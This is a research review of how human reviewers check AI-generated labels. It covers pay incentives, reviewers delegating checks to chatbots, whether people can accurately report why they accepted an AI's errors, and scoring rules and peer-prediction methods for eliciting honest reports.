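People's motives are harder to identify when they review labels than when they answer surveys. In a survey, answering yes to a filter question creates more work, so the tendency to agree and the wish to save time push answers in opposite directions. In label review, yes is both the agreeable and the quick answer to "Is this correct?" Researchers could separate the two motives by asking some reviewers "Is this wrong?" instead.

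Preventing this kind of cheating should cost less than getting people to search for errors. If typing a correction takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who values their time at $12 an hour gives up 10 cents' worth of time to report an error they have already found. A bonus of just over 10 cents for a correct label would make reporting it worthwhile, however rarely the AI is wrong. The bonus needed to get people to search, however, grows as errors become rarer.

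### When people know they are training an AI

Reviewers' labels often become training data, and people may behave differently when an AI will learn from their answers or report on their behalf. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants earned 1 to 6 cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. Reporting a six every time earned 60 cents, while honest reports earned 35 cents on average.

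Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it for them. They instructed the program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing one of three datasets to train it, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". One dataset contained only honest reports, another contained some inflated reports, and the third contained only sixes.

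The table gives approximate results from two studies. All 597 people in the first study had to use the method they were assigned. The 801 people in the second could use the program or report the rolls themselves, and the results for the program come from those who chose it. The last column shows what would happen if everyone picked a dataset or a dial setting at random.

| Method of reporting | Participants who were honest | Honest if choosing at random |
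|---|---|---|
| Participant reports the rolls | 95% | – |
| Program follows the participant's rules | 75% | – |
| Program learns from a dataset the participant chooses | 50% | 33% |
| Program follows a dial setting | 15% | 14% |

The result for the dial is hard to interpret because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it carelessly would probably have counted as a cheat. Confusion is less likely to explain the result for the datasets, since most people in a separate test correctly predicted how a program trained on each dataset would behave.

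Köbis and colleagues argue that datasets and dials make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without stating it. But honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, even though this required them to spell out any false report. The researchers had not expected that result, and their argument doesn't explain it.

The comparison with label review is limited, because these participants earned more when the program lied, while a reviewer usually gains nothing when an AI learns from a wrong label. But a reviewer who accepts a label they know is wrong might make a similar excuse, that the AI made the false claim and they only let it stand. None of these experiments tested whether people find accepting a false label easier than typing one.

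Not everyone cheated when paid to. In a later study, Köbis and colleagues hired 975 people to report die rolls according to other participants' written instructions and paid them more if they complied. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half of them refused.

People may also give up money to influence what an AI learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to 24 proposals, half from other people and half from an AI. Some knew that their responses would train an AI they would play against in a later session.

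Those who were training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $1 to $3, but responded to fairer offers much as the others did. They gave up very little money by doing this, because participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and less than a cent on average. In a second experiment, people training the AI still rejected more of the unfair offers when only other participants would face it.

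The effect also lasted. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments on the same question in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often when they played again, even though they knew their responses would no longer train it.

The participants' motives are uncertain. The researchers did not ask about them, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university news release. In the 2023 experiments, people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, which may have made them feel watched. The findings raise the possibility that label reviewers who care about what an AI learns would correct its errors more carefully without extra pay. But they might also record the answer they want the AI to give instead of the one their employer's rules require. Responses in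 the ultimatum game aren't right or wrong, so these experiments can't show which is more likely.

Reporting to a computer may itself make people less honest. Treiman and colleagues' 2023 paper cites an experiment in which people cheated more when reporting coin tosses to a machine than to a person. Reviewers on crowdwork platforms normally submit their answers through a web page.

### Handing the check to another AI

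A reviewer can also give the item to a chatbot and submit its answer. If the employer asked for the reviewer's own judgment, this is cheating even when the answer is right. The employer could probably have bought a second AI's answer for less, and the two AIs may make the same mistakes.

Some earlier estimates suggested that many crowdworkers use AI in their work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites research that put the figure at 33% to 46% among Mechanical Turk workers summarising text, and a survey in which 34% of participants said they had used AI.

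In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of cheating, mainly because these people had copied questions from the survey and pasted in long answers from elsewhere. They also counted anyone who admitted to using AI. Both groups received $1.25 for a five-minute survey, so the rate of pay can't explain the difference. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, a sign that some may have been working together.

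The researchers also tried to discourage AI use. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they suspected none of them of doing so, compared with 4 of the 50 people they had not asked. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting. This seems to have reduced AI use, although they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants. Even with copying and pasting blocked, 29% of participants gave poor answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question.

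These methods can miss people who use AI and wrongly flag people who don't. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used more direct evidence, the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They looked for conversations that took place during a study and helped to answer it. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

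ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over the period. Of the 408 people, 68% had used it at least once, but the 21 heaviest users produced 64% of the submissions that involved it. The true rate of AI use could be higher than 1%, because about three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services that the researchers could not observe. It could also be lower among Prolific workers in general, since many of them use ChatGPT less often. Sehgal and colleagues usually did not know whether a study allowed AI, so they do not call every case cheating.

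People who used ChatGPT had little reason to fear losing their pay. Employers approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved it, about the same as for other submissions. The researchers also found 60 cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the employer had decided whether to pay. Employers paid for all 60. About half of the submissions that involved ChatGPT used it for choices, ratings or exact answers, which are also typical of label review. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended answers.

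The evidence on pay is much weaker. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was more common in better-paid submissions, even after adjusting for task length and how often each person used ChatGPT. This doesn't show that higher pay causes people to use AI, because better-paid studies may involve harder questions or more writing, which would also make a chatbot more useful. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 155 researchers who work with language data, concludes that little is still known about how incentives and working conditions encourage AI use.

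Economic reasoning also leaves the question open. Higher base pay gives workers more to lose if an employer rejects their submission, but this deters few of them from using AI if employers almost never reject work for that reason. An accuracy bonus makes a chatbot more attractive to workers who think it is more accurate than they are. If they are right, the bonus may improve the labels but reduce human checking.

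Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial that could provide the first experimental evidence. They plan to recruit about 3,000 people through Prolific and vary four features of the job:

- Base pay is either high or low.
- There is no bonus, a low bonus or a high bonus.
- Tools that discourage AI use are either present or absent.
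- Some participants face a moral appeal and a financial penalty for using AI, while others face neither.

The combinations of these features make 24 versions of the job. Participants label data, summarise text, solve probability problems and answer questions about their attitudes. The researchers will look for signs of AI use in participants' typing, pasting and writing, and ask them whether they used AI.

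Each version would have about 125 people, but comparisons of a single feature can use far more, such as about 1,000 at each level of the bonus. The researchers vary base pay between job listings, so it could affect who signs up as well as how they work. The registry lists the trial as in development, with an end date of December 31, 2026, and gives no results.

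## Can people say why they accepted an AI's error?

Reviewers' explanations of why they accepted a wrong label are often unreliable for telling an honest mistake from low effort or cheating. Some reviewers lie, but people with nothing to hide can also be wrong about what influenced their choices. People answer more accurately when asked what they looked at a moment ago than when asked for their reasons in general.

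The evidence closest to label review comes from two experiments, one with teachers who checked grades and one with students who took advice from ChatGPT. They can show how well people's statements match their behaviour, but neither varied pay, so they can't show how pay affects what people say or do.

### Three uses for a reason, and three ways it can fail

Suppose a reviewer accepts an emissions figure that the AI took from the wrong year. The employer may want the reviewer to explain why, so it can find the cause and decide what to change. It may also want to train the AI on reviewers' explanations as well as their labels, or to decide whether to give this reviewer more work.

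A reviewer's reason for accepting a label can serve one purpose but not another. If a reviewer guesses that a label is right and then thinks of a sound argument for it, the argument may be useful training data, but it is a false account of how the reviewer decided.

The reviewer may fail to give the real reason because they don't know it. Perhaps seeing the AI's figure first made a similar number in the table look right, without the reviewer noticing. They may also have forgotten the reason, which is likely if they are asked after reviewing 200 tables. Or they may not want to admit that they saw the error and accepted it to avoid typing a correction. In all three cases the reviewer might say, "I checked it and it looked right."

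The best way to help people explain why they accepted an AI's error depends on what stops them. Asking sooner helps people who would forget. A promise not to punish anyone may help people who are afraid to answer, but it doesn't help people who don't know why they accepted the error.

### When people infer their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Someone asked for a reason looks for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and reports it. The answer is right when that cause happens to be the real one.

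In one of their studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

A second study is more like label review, because participants saw someone else's figure before giving their own. Sixty students guessed the average behavior of people at their university in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This information strongly influenced the guesses about some experiments and had no effect on others, but students said they had relied on it moderately in every case. Reviewers who say that an AI's label influenced them "a little" may be no better at judging its influence.

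People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted much the same effect. This suggests that both groups relied on a general belief about what moves readers, and that reading the passage gave students no special knowledge of its effect on them.

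Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in these studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have known that position affected their choice but denied it because they didn't want to look silly. In other studies, the influence people failed to mention may have been only one of several causes, so the reason they gave could have been partly true.

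### Better answers to narrower questions

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many of these failures come from asking the wrong question. In their account, people can report what they paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory or soon afterwards. If they never paid attention to something, they can't remember it and have to infer an answer. Shoppers comparing the quality of stockings, for example, don't need to think about where each pair is lying.

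In some experiments, people's reports closely matched their behaviour. In one card-sorting task, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 turns. In another, the reasons people gave were consistent with their choices on all but 2 of 1,962 turns. Consistency doesn't prove that a reason caused a choice, because people can invent a reason that fits. But such close agreement would be unlikely if what people say about their thinking had nothing to do with what they do.

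What people report also depends on how and when they are asked. In several older experiments, people learned lists of word pairs, and an earlier list made a later one easier to learn. When the experimenters asked informally at the end, nobody reported being aware of this. Other researchers then ran a similar experiment, but showed people each word again and asked what had come to mind when they first saw it. Most people reported using at least one word from the earlier lists. People who had practised the list ten extra times reported this less often, probably because remembering the pairs had become automatic. Reviewers who have checked hundreds of similar tables may have little to report for the same reason.

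An employer who follows this advice would ask "Which row did you compare with the AI's figure?" straight after an item, rather than "Why did you accept these labels?" at the end of the job. The reviewer is more likely to remember the answer, and the employer can check it. Ericsson and Simon point out that no researcher would let people show they had solved a problem by raising a hand, without giving the solution. Naming the row is closer to giving the solution than clicking "Correct", which is a lot like raising a hand. A reviewer who never looked at the table will struggle to name the row.

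Such questions take time and can change how reviewers check. A reviewer who expects to be asked to name the row has a new reason to look for it. The employer may welcome the extra care, but the answers will no longer show how people check when nobody asks.

### Teachers who distrusted AI but kept its harsh grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared what people think of an AI with how they treat its errors. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, a checklist that marked each answer right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithm had. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade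 was too lenient. Each teacher saw one of the four combinations and then gave their own grade.

The main measure was how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place was 3 points off.

| Grade of 5 was | Average distance, grade from a colleague | Average distance, grade from AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
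| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from AI. The researchers estimate a 22% difference after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. They found no significant difference for lenient grades, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

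Teachers could easily work out the fair grade from the checklist, so lack of information can't explain why the AI label mattered. Pay can't explain it either, because the researchers gave the same €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whatever grade the teacher chose.

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility and whether they understood the reasons for the grade. On average they rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague. They were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students at all, averaging −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet their grading suggests that they checked the AI's harsh grades less strictly than a colleague's. A school that had only their opinions would probably conclude that they would check an AI's grades at least as strictly, and might even try to persuade them to trust it more. Megalokonomou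 told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

The contrast is between teachers' average opinions and average grades, so it doesn't show that the most distrustful teachers were the least careful. Individual attitudes may still have mattered, as they did among Beck and colleagues' reviewers, where people who viewed AI favourably accepted more of its errors. Teachers' descriptions of their own skills were no better a guide to how vigilant they were. The AI label clearly affected those who considered themselves good with technology and had no clear effect on the others, but the evidence that the two groups differed is weak.

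It is uncertain why teachers went easier on a harsh AI than on a harsh colleague. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. In a statistical analysis, Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to perceived ability. But this explanation only works if teachers thought the harsh AI more able than the harsh colleague, and on average they thought it less able. This gap was smaller for harsh grades than for lenient ones, which might explain why teachers respected the harsh AI more than the lenient AI, but not why they respected it more than the harsh colleague.

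Teachers also rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so someone who had just left a 5 almost unchanged may have given ratings that made that decision look reasonable. The researchers never asked teachers why they chose their grade, so the experiment cannot show whether teachers would have named the AI label as a reason.

### Do students know how much they follow ChatGPT?

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) asked people directly how much an AI had influenced them. In the experiment, 342 students at a Chinese university answered 24 multiple-choice questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. Another gave a first answer, consulted ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. A third did the same but had to answer three short questions before each final answer, including what their own reason was and what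 would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. Everyone received a small course credit or a similar acknowledgment that did not depend on accuracy.

After each question, students who had used ChatGPT rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as "The AI advice influenced my final answer." The average of these ratings is their stated reliance. Their actual reliance is the share of their final answers that matched ChatGPT's last recommendation. Because the two are on different scales, Ren converted each into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a student is above or below the average of all students with ChatGPT. The gap is then

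z(stated reliance) − z(actual reliance)

A student with average ratings who matches ChatGPT one standard deviation more often than average has a gap of −1. Ren takes a negative gap to mean that the student underestimates their reliance.

| | ChatGPT only | ChatGPT with reflection questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Correlation between stated reliance and matching ChatGPT's answer | 0.24 | 0.51 |
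| ChatGPT's wrong recommendations accepted | 62.4% | 39.7% |

On these figures, students had only a rough idea of when they were following ChatGPT, and the reflection questions made them more aware of it and better at rejecting bad advice. Students who used ChatGPT without these questions became more confident, by 9 points out of 100. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators similarly became more confident when they were given suggestions, though the suggestions didn't make them faster.

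However, the measure uses z-scores, which only compare students with one another. If every student greatly underestimated ChatGPT's influence by the same amount, all the gaps would be zero. The measure also treats matching ChatGPT's answer as being influenced by it, but a student may have chosen that answer before asking. Such a student would be right to report no influence, and the formula would wrongly count that report as underestimation.

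Some of the published figures also contradict one another. Without reflection questions, ChatGPT was right 66% of the time and students accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations. Even if they answered correctly every time they rejected a wrong one, they would have had to accept about 90% of its right recommendations to reach their reported accuracy of 72%. They would then have matched ChatGPT on about 81% of all questions, but Ren reports 59%. The average gaps are inconsistent too. The two groups were the same size and the z-scores are relative to both together, so if one group's average gap is −0.22, the other's should be +0.22.

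So either some of these numbers are wrong, or Ren calculated them differently from the description. The experiment shows one way to compare stated with actual influence, but its estimates of the gap between them and of how much reflection helps need confirmation.

Ren also asked students, once they knew whether they had been right, to rate how much their own ability and effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task had contributed to the result. Students without the reflection questions were more inclined to credit themselves for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the task for wrong ones. Bad advice may really have caused a mistake, so blaming ChatGPT isn't necessarily an excuse. But an employer who wants to compare reviewers' reasons for good and bad decisions should collect those reasons before telling reviewers which decisions were right.

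### What behaviour can establish

Employers can also infer how reviewers work from what they do. Each kind of evidence answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the item | A very short time rules out a thorough check | Whether a longer time went on checking |
| Opening the source document | A reviewer who never opened it did not check the label against it | Whether a reviewer who opened it read the relevant part |
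| Answers before and after seeing the AI's | Whether the person moved towards the AI's answer | Why they moved, and what they would do if they saw the AI's label first |
| Planted errors | How many of those errors the reviewer misses | Whether the reviewer overlooked, skipped or hid them, and whether real errors are as easy to find |
| A stated reason | What the reviewer is willing to say, including details the employer can check | Whether the reason was the cause |

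Time is the easiest measure to record, but it is also the most easily misread. Ren's students spent 105 seconds on each question with the reflection questions and 86 seconds without them, but some of the extra time must have gone on answering the reflection questions. Clicks are more specific. The fact-checkers who opened a Google search less often when the AI seemed certain were clearly looking for less outside evidence. But an employer can record this only if reviewers have to open a link to see the evidence, which they don't when the emissions table is already on the screen.

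Comparing people's answers before and after they receive advice measures its influence more directly. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used this design with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The doctors made decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection, received a diagnostic result, and then decided again. The researchers told some doctors that the result was an AI prediction and others that it came from a common dipstick test, while keeping its accuracy the same. Any difference in how far the two groups changed their decisions would show the effect of calling the result an AI prediction, without relying on the doctors' own explanations. Ordinary label review doesn't allow this comparison because reviewers see the AI's label from the start. Asking them for their own answer first would remove much of the saving that pre-annotation is supposed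 to bring.

With data on enough decisions, researchers can even identify mistakes that people would be unlikely to report. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information. If a doctor and an AI both suspect a disease because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had noticed a different sign. A doctor who counts the shadow twice can hardly report doing so, because a doctor who noticed the mistake would correct it. This kind of analysis depends on a model of how people ought to combine evidence, so researchers have to trust that model instead of people's own explanations.

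Planted errors are the most useful evidence of neglect because the employer knows the right answer. If the employer also randomly varies one feature of the job, as Goulas and colleagues did with the source of the grade, the results can show what caused a difference between groups, but not why a particular reviewer missed a particular error.

Combining the measures narrows down why a reviewer accepted an error. If a reviewer accepts a planted error without opening the table, the employer knows they didn't check it against the table, whatever they say. If the reviewer opened the table and spent a minute on it, they may have misread it, misunderstood the rules, or found the error and kept quiet. Asking which row they used could reveal a misreading. But reviewers who kept quiet can name the wrong row on purpose, and they will probably do so unless they would lose less or gain more by being honest.

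## Can payment make people report their reasons honestly?

Payment can encourage reviewers to report honestly how likely they think a label is to be right, because the employer can compare their estimates with the correct answer. It can't do the same for a reason such as "I was too tired to look", because nothing later shows whether it was true. An employer can instead pay reviewers whose reasons fit what other reviewers say, or whose methods prove useful, but reviewers can still earn money by giving false reasons under both schemes.

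Payment doesn't always make people report probabilities honestly either. In one series of experiments, people reported them less truthfully when they knew exactly how the payment worked.

### What honesty costs a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer earns $4 for a session and accepts a wrong emissions figure without looking at the table. If the employer asks why, a reviewer who admits not looking could lose the $4 and some future work, since Prolific lets employers reject submissions that clearly show no effort. The reviewer loses nothing by saying "I checked it and it looked right." Careful and careless reviewers would both say this, so the employer learns very little from it. An admission is more informative, because few people would falsely confess to something that could lose them money.

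The employer can promise not to punish reviewers for the reasons they give, but reviewers have to believe the promise. Paying them before asking for their reasons would make it more credible, though by then they may have forgotten the item. The employer could instead ask right after each item and have a third party hold the answers until everyone has been paid.

The promise of no penalty should cover what reviewers say about their work, but not the quality of the work. If a confession cancelled the penalty for missing an error on a gold item, reviewers could skip every check and confess each time. The employer can prevent this by basing pay on reviewers' accuracy on the gold items, regardless of the reasons they report.

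Anonymity also protects reviewers. It prevents the employer from using the answers to decide whom to hire again, but the employer can still estimate how common neglect is. In a method called *randomised response*, each reviewer privately tosses a coin before answering "Did you accept any label without checking it?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a yes doesn't prove that a reviewer skipped a check. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin, and the other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of reviewers skipped a check. Reviewers who don't trust the method can still say no when they should say yes.

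These measures all make it easier to be honest, but none of them rewards honesty. A reviewer may still be embarrassed, or may type "looked right" because it is quicker than explaining. Paying an extra 20p for "I didn't check" wouldn't help, because reviewers who had checked could say it too. A payment that depends only on the reason given rewards that reason whether or not it is true, so a payment that rewards honesty must also depend on something connected with the truth.

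### Paying for an honest probability

When the question is whether a label is right, the employer can check reviewers' reports against the answer key for the gold items. The employer can ask reviewers for the probability that the AI's label is right and pay them with a *scoring rule*, a formula that gives them the highest expected pay when they report the probability they believe.

The quadratic scoring rule is a common example. Let *r* be the reported probability, and *o* be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The employer pays 1 − (*r* − *o*)² pounds. The table shows what this means for a reviewer who believes the label has a 0.7 chance of being right.

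| Probability reported | Pay if the label is right | Pay if the label is wrong | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75p | 75p | 75p |
| 0.6 | 84p | 64p | 78p |
| 0.7 | 91p | 51p | 79p |
| 0.8 | 96p | 36p | 78p |
| 1 | £1 | 0p | 70p |

The honest report has the highest expected pay. This would not be true if the employer used a simpler formula, paying *r* pounds for a right label and 1 − *r* pounds for a wrong one. The same reviewer would then expect 58p from saying 0.7 and 70p from saying 1, and so would do better to exaggerate.

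Under the quadratic rule, someone who believes *p* but reports *r* loses (*r* − *p*)² pounds on average. A reviewer who has found an error and thinks the label has only a 0.05 chance of being right would lose 81p by reporting 0.95. That loss is a strong reason not to hide the error if every item is a gold item. If only one in twenty is, the expected loss falls to about 4p, which may be worth less to the reviewer than the time saved by not typing a correction.

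Even an honest probability doesn't always reveal neglect. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who never looks at the table can truthfully report 0.95 for every label. Someone who studied the table and misread it might give the same figure. The employer can tell the two apart only over many items, because a reviewer who checks should report high probabilities for some labels and low ones for others.

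### Why explaining the payment can backfire

The quadratic rule relies on people caring only about their average pay. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to report 0.5, which pays 75p whatever happens. To avoid this problem, economists often use the same formula to set the chance of winning a prize, so 91p becomes a 91% chance. A person who wants the best overall chance of winning should then report honestly, however they feel about risk.

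In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this version on students in Pittsburgh. They told participants the chance that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked for the probability that the urn was red. Participants only had to repeat the number, and the researchers counted any other answer as a false report.

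The prize was $8. Everyone learned that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 people received different amounts of detail about how the payment worked.

| What participants knew about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| Their chances of winning with each possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator that worked out the overall chance | 32.5% |
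| A description in words, without the chances | 24.5% |
| Only that an accurate report was best | 21.7% |

People who saw the chances often moved their reports towards 50%. Suppose the urn has an 80% chance of being red. An honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% gives a 91% chance if it is red and a 51% chance if it is blue, and lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Some participants may have wanted the extra protection against a blue urn, while others may have failed to work out the overall chance. The improvement with the calculator suggests that confusion was part of the problem.

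Keeping the figures from reviewers might not work for long. Another group started without the figures, but after each of ten rounds they saw what chance of winning their reports had given them. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Reviewers who see their earnings over hundreds of items could also start to make more false reports.

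The ordinary quadratic rule had a similar weakness. Danz and colleagues found that 39.2% of reports were false when people had details of the payment, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, used the original data to confirm the movement towards 50% in the prize experiment. This supports the analysis but doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way.

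Employers may still have reason to pay for probabilities despite these results. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reported their beliefs more accurately when paid for accuracy under a suitable rule than when not. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment methods online with simply asking people what they believed. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, the complex methods didn't always produce better data. An employer who uses a scoring rule would probably do best to describe it in words and leave out the table of payoffs.

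### No answer key for motives

A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare with the report. The employer can check an emissions figure against the answer key, but has no record of whether a reviewer accepted it out of trust, boredom or a wish to avoid typing. Asking for a probability instead of a reason doesn't solve this. If a reviewer says there is a 70% chance that tiredness made them miss the error, the employer still has no value for *o*.

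The employer could pay for accurate answers to a question it can check, such as whether the reviewer opened the source document. But the employer can already get that answer from click records, which can't show why a reviewer left the document closed.

The employer could also ask reviewers to predict their own behaviour, such as how likely they are to open the next document. But reviewers control the outcome, so the payment would reward them for predicting neglect and then making the prediction come true. Under the quadratic rule, someone who honestly gives a 50% chance earns 75p, while someone who says 0% and then leaves the document closed earns £1.

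Hao and Houser (2011), in *Honest Lies*, created a similar temptation with a four-sided die. Participants first gave a probability for each face, and a quadratic scoring rule determined their pay. They then rolled the die. In one group an experimenter checked the result, and in the other participants rolled in private and reported their first roll themselves.

Giving each face its true probability of 25% earned $15.63 whatever the roll. A person rolling in private could earn $25 by predicting one face with certainty and then claiming to have rolled it. Hardly anyone tried this. About 95% of the people who rolled in private gave no face a probability above 50%, and predictions did not differ significantly between people who rolled in private and people whose rolls were checked.

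Many of them then lied about the roll. In the private group, 71% reported the result that paid them the most under their own predictions, compared with about 30% expected if everyone had been honest. In the group with checked rolls, 36% did. Hao and Houser estimate that only 44% had an intrinsic preference for honesty. People who reported the best-paid result had given up about $6 of the possible $25 by making predictions that looked honest.

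These participants were willing to pay to look honest, even if they were going to lie. The same wish could make reviewers give respectable reasons for their mistakes and turn down a small payment for telling the truth. But admitting neglect makes a reviewer look honest as well as careless, so the wish could also lead reviewers to admit it. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which combines data from 90 experimental studies, concludes that people lie surprisingly little, mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

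An employer might use this concern for appearances by asking reviewers, before they start, what they will check. Hao and Houser (2017) found in *Perceptions, intentions, and cheating* that having to announce possibly dishonest actions in advance could deter people from carrying them out. A reviewer who has promised to open every table may be more reluctant to skip one. The experiment didn't involve label review, though, and a promise can't explain why someone later missed an error.

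### Using other reviewers as the answer key

When there is no right answer to check against, an employer can compare reviewers' reports with one another. Methods for doing this, known as *peer prediction*, rely on the fact that people who have had the same experience often have something in common.

Suppose the employer asks reviewers who accepted a wrong label whether they found the rule for that item unclear. Suppose also that one rule in ten is badly written, and that 80% of readers find a badly written rule unclear, compared with 20% for a well-written rule. A reviewer who found the rule unclear has some evidence that it is badly written, so they should expect more of the others to have found it unclear too.

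Simply paying reviewers to agree with each other would not encourage honest reports here. When one reviewer finds the rule unclear, there is only a 38% chance that another reviewer of the same item does too, so the first would be more likely to match the second by falsely saying "clear".

The employer can solve this by turning each answer into a forecast of whether the next reviewer will say "unclear", then using the quadratic rule to score the forecast against what that reviewer says. An answer of "unclear" becomes a forecast of 38%, and an answer of "clear" becomes a forecast of 22%. If the other reviewers are honest, a truthful answer gives the better forecast.

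The reward for honesty is small, since a reviewer who lies loses less than 3p on average when the maximum payment is £1. Reviewers earn an average of about 81p each if everyone is honest, but 95p each if everyone says "clear" whatever they really think, and nobody can then gain by giving a different answer. The method also requires the employer to know how often rules are badly written and how reviewers react to them.

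The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require this knowledge. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

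This can reward honesty because people's own behaviour affects what they expect of others. Suppose the employer asks reviewers whether they checked a table. Those who skipped it predict that 35% of reviewers skipped it, while those who checked it predict that 20% skipped it. The table of expected scores shows what each kind of reviewer should expect from each answer if they trust their own prediction and everyone else is honest.

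| Reviewer | Score for "I didn't check" | Score for "I checked" |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the table | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Checked the table | −0.11 | +0.04 |

Reviewers who checked and reviewers who didn't both expect to do better by telling the truth. But if all the reviewers say "I checked" and predict that everyone else will too, the answer is exactly as common as predicted, so it scores zero, and nothing in the results shows that anyone lied. Reviewers might accept that score if they feared losing future work by admitting they hadn't checked.

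Reviewers can all arrive at "I checked it and it looked right" without conspiring, because it is easy to think of, creates no extra work and is what the employer hopes to hear. Some may also be in contact, since Xu and Malkin found signs that participants on Mechanical Turk were working together.

Comparing reviewers' answers works best for reasons that come from something they share, such as a confusing rule or a blurred photograph. If one person missed an error because they were tired, another person's answer is little help in checking that.

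### Paying for a method that helps another AI

Another option is to pay for how useful a description is, regardless of whether it is true. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) included such a bonus in *Confirmation bias*, a study of how well people judge an AI's answers. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four difficult questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem and then gave a final answer. They also explained their conclusions and described their strategies. GPT-3.5's initial answer was right for three of the four questions.

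The researchers told all participants that another AI would later try to imitate their process and strategies. Half also learned that they would receive £6 if this imitation raised the AI's accuracy on other questions by at least 10 percentage points. The rest were eligible for the same bonus but didn't know about it. Both groups earned £18.16 for taking part and knew that a successful method could bring them invitations to more exclusive studies, so the experiment tested only the effect of knowing about the £6.

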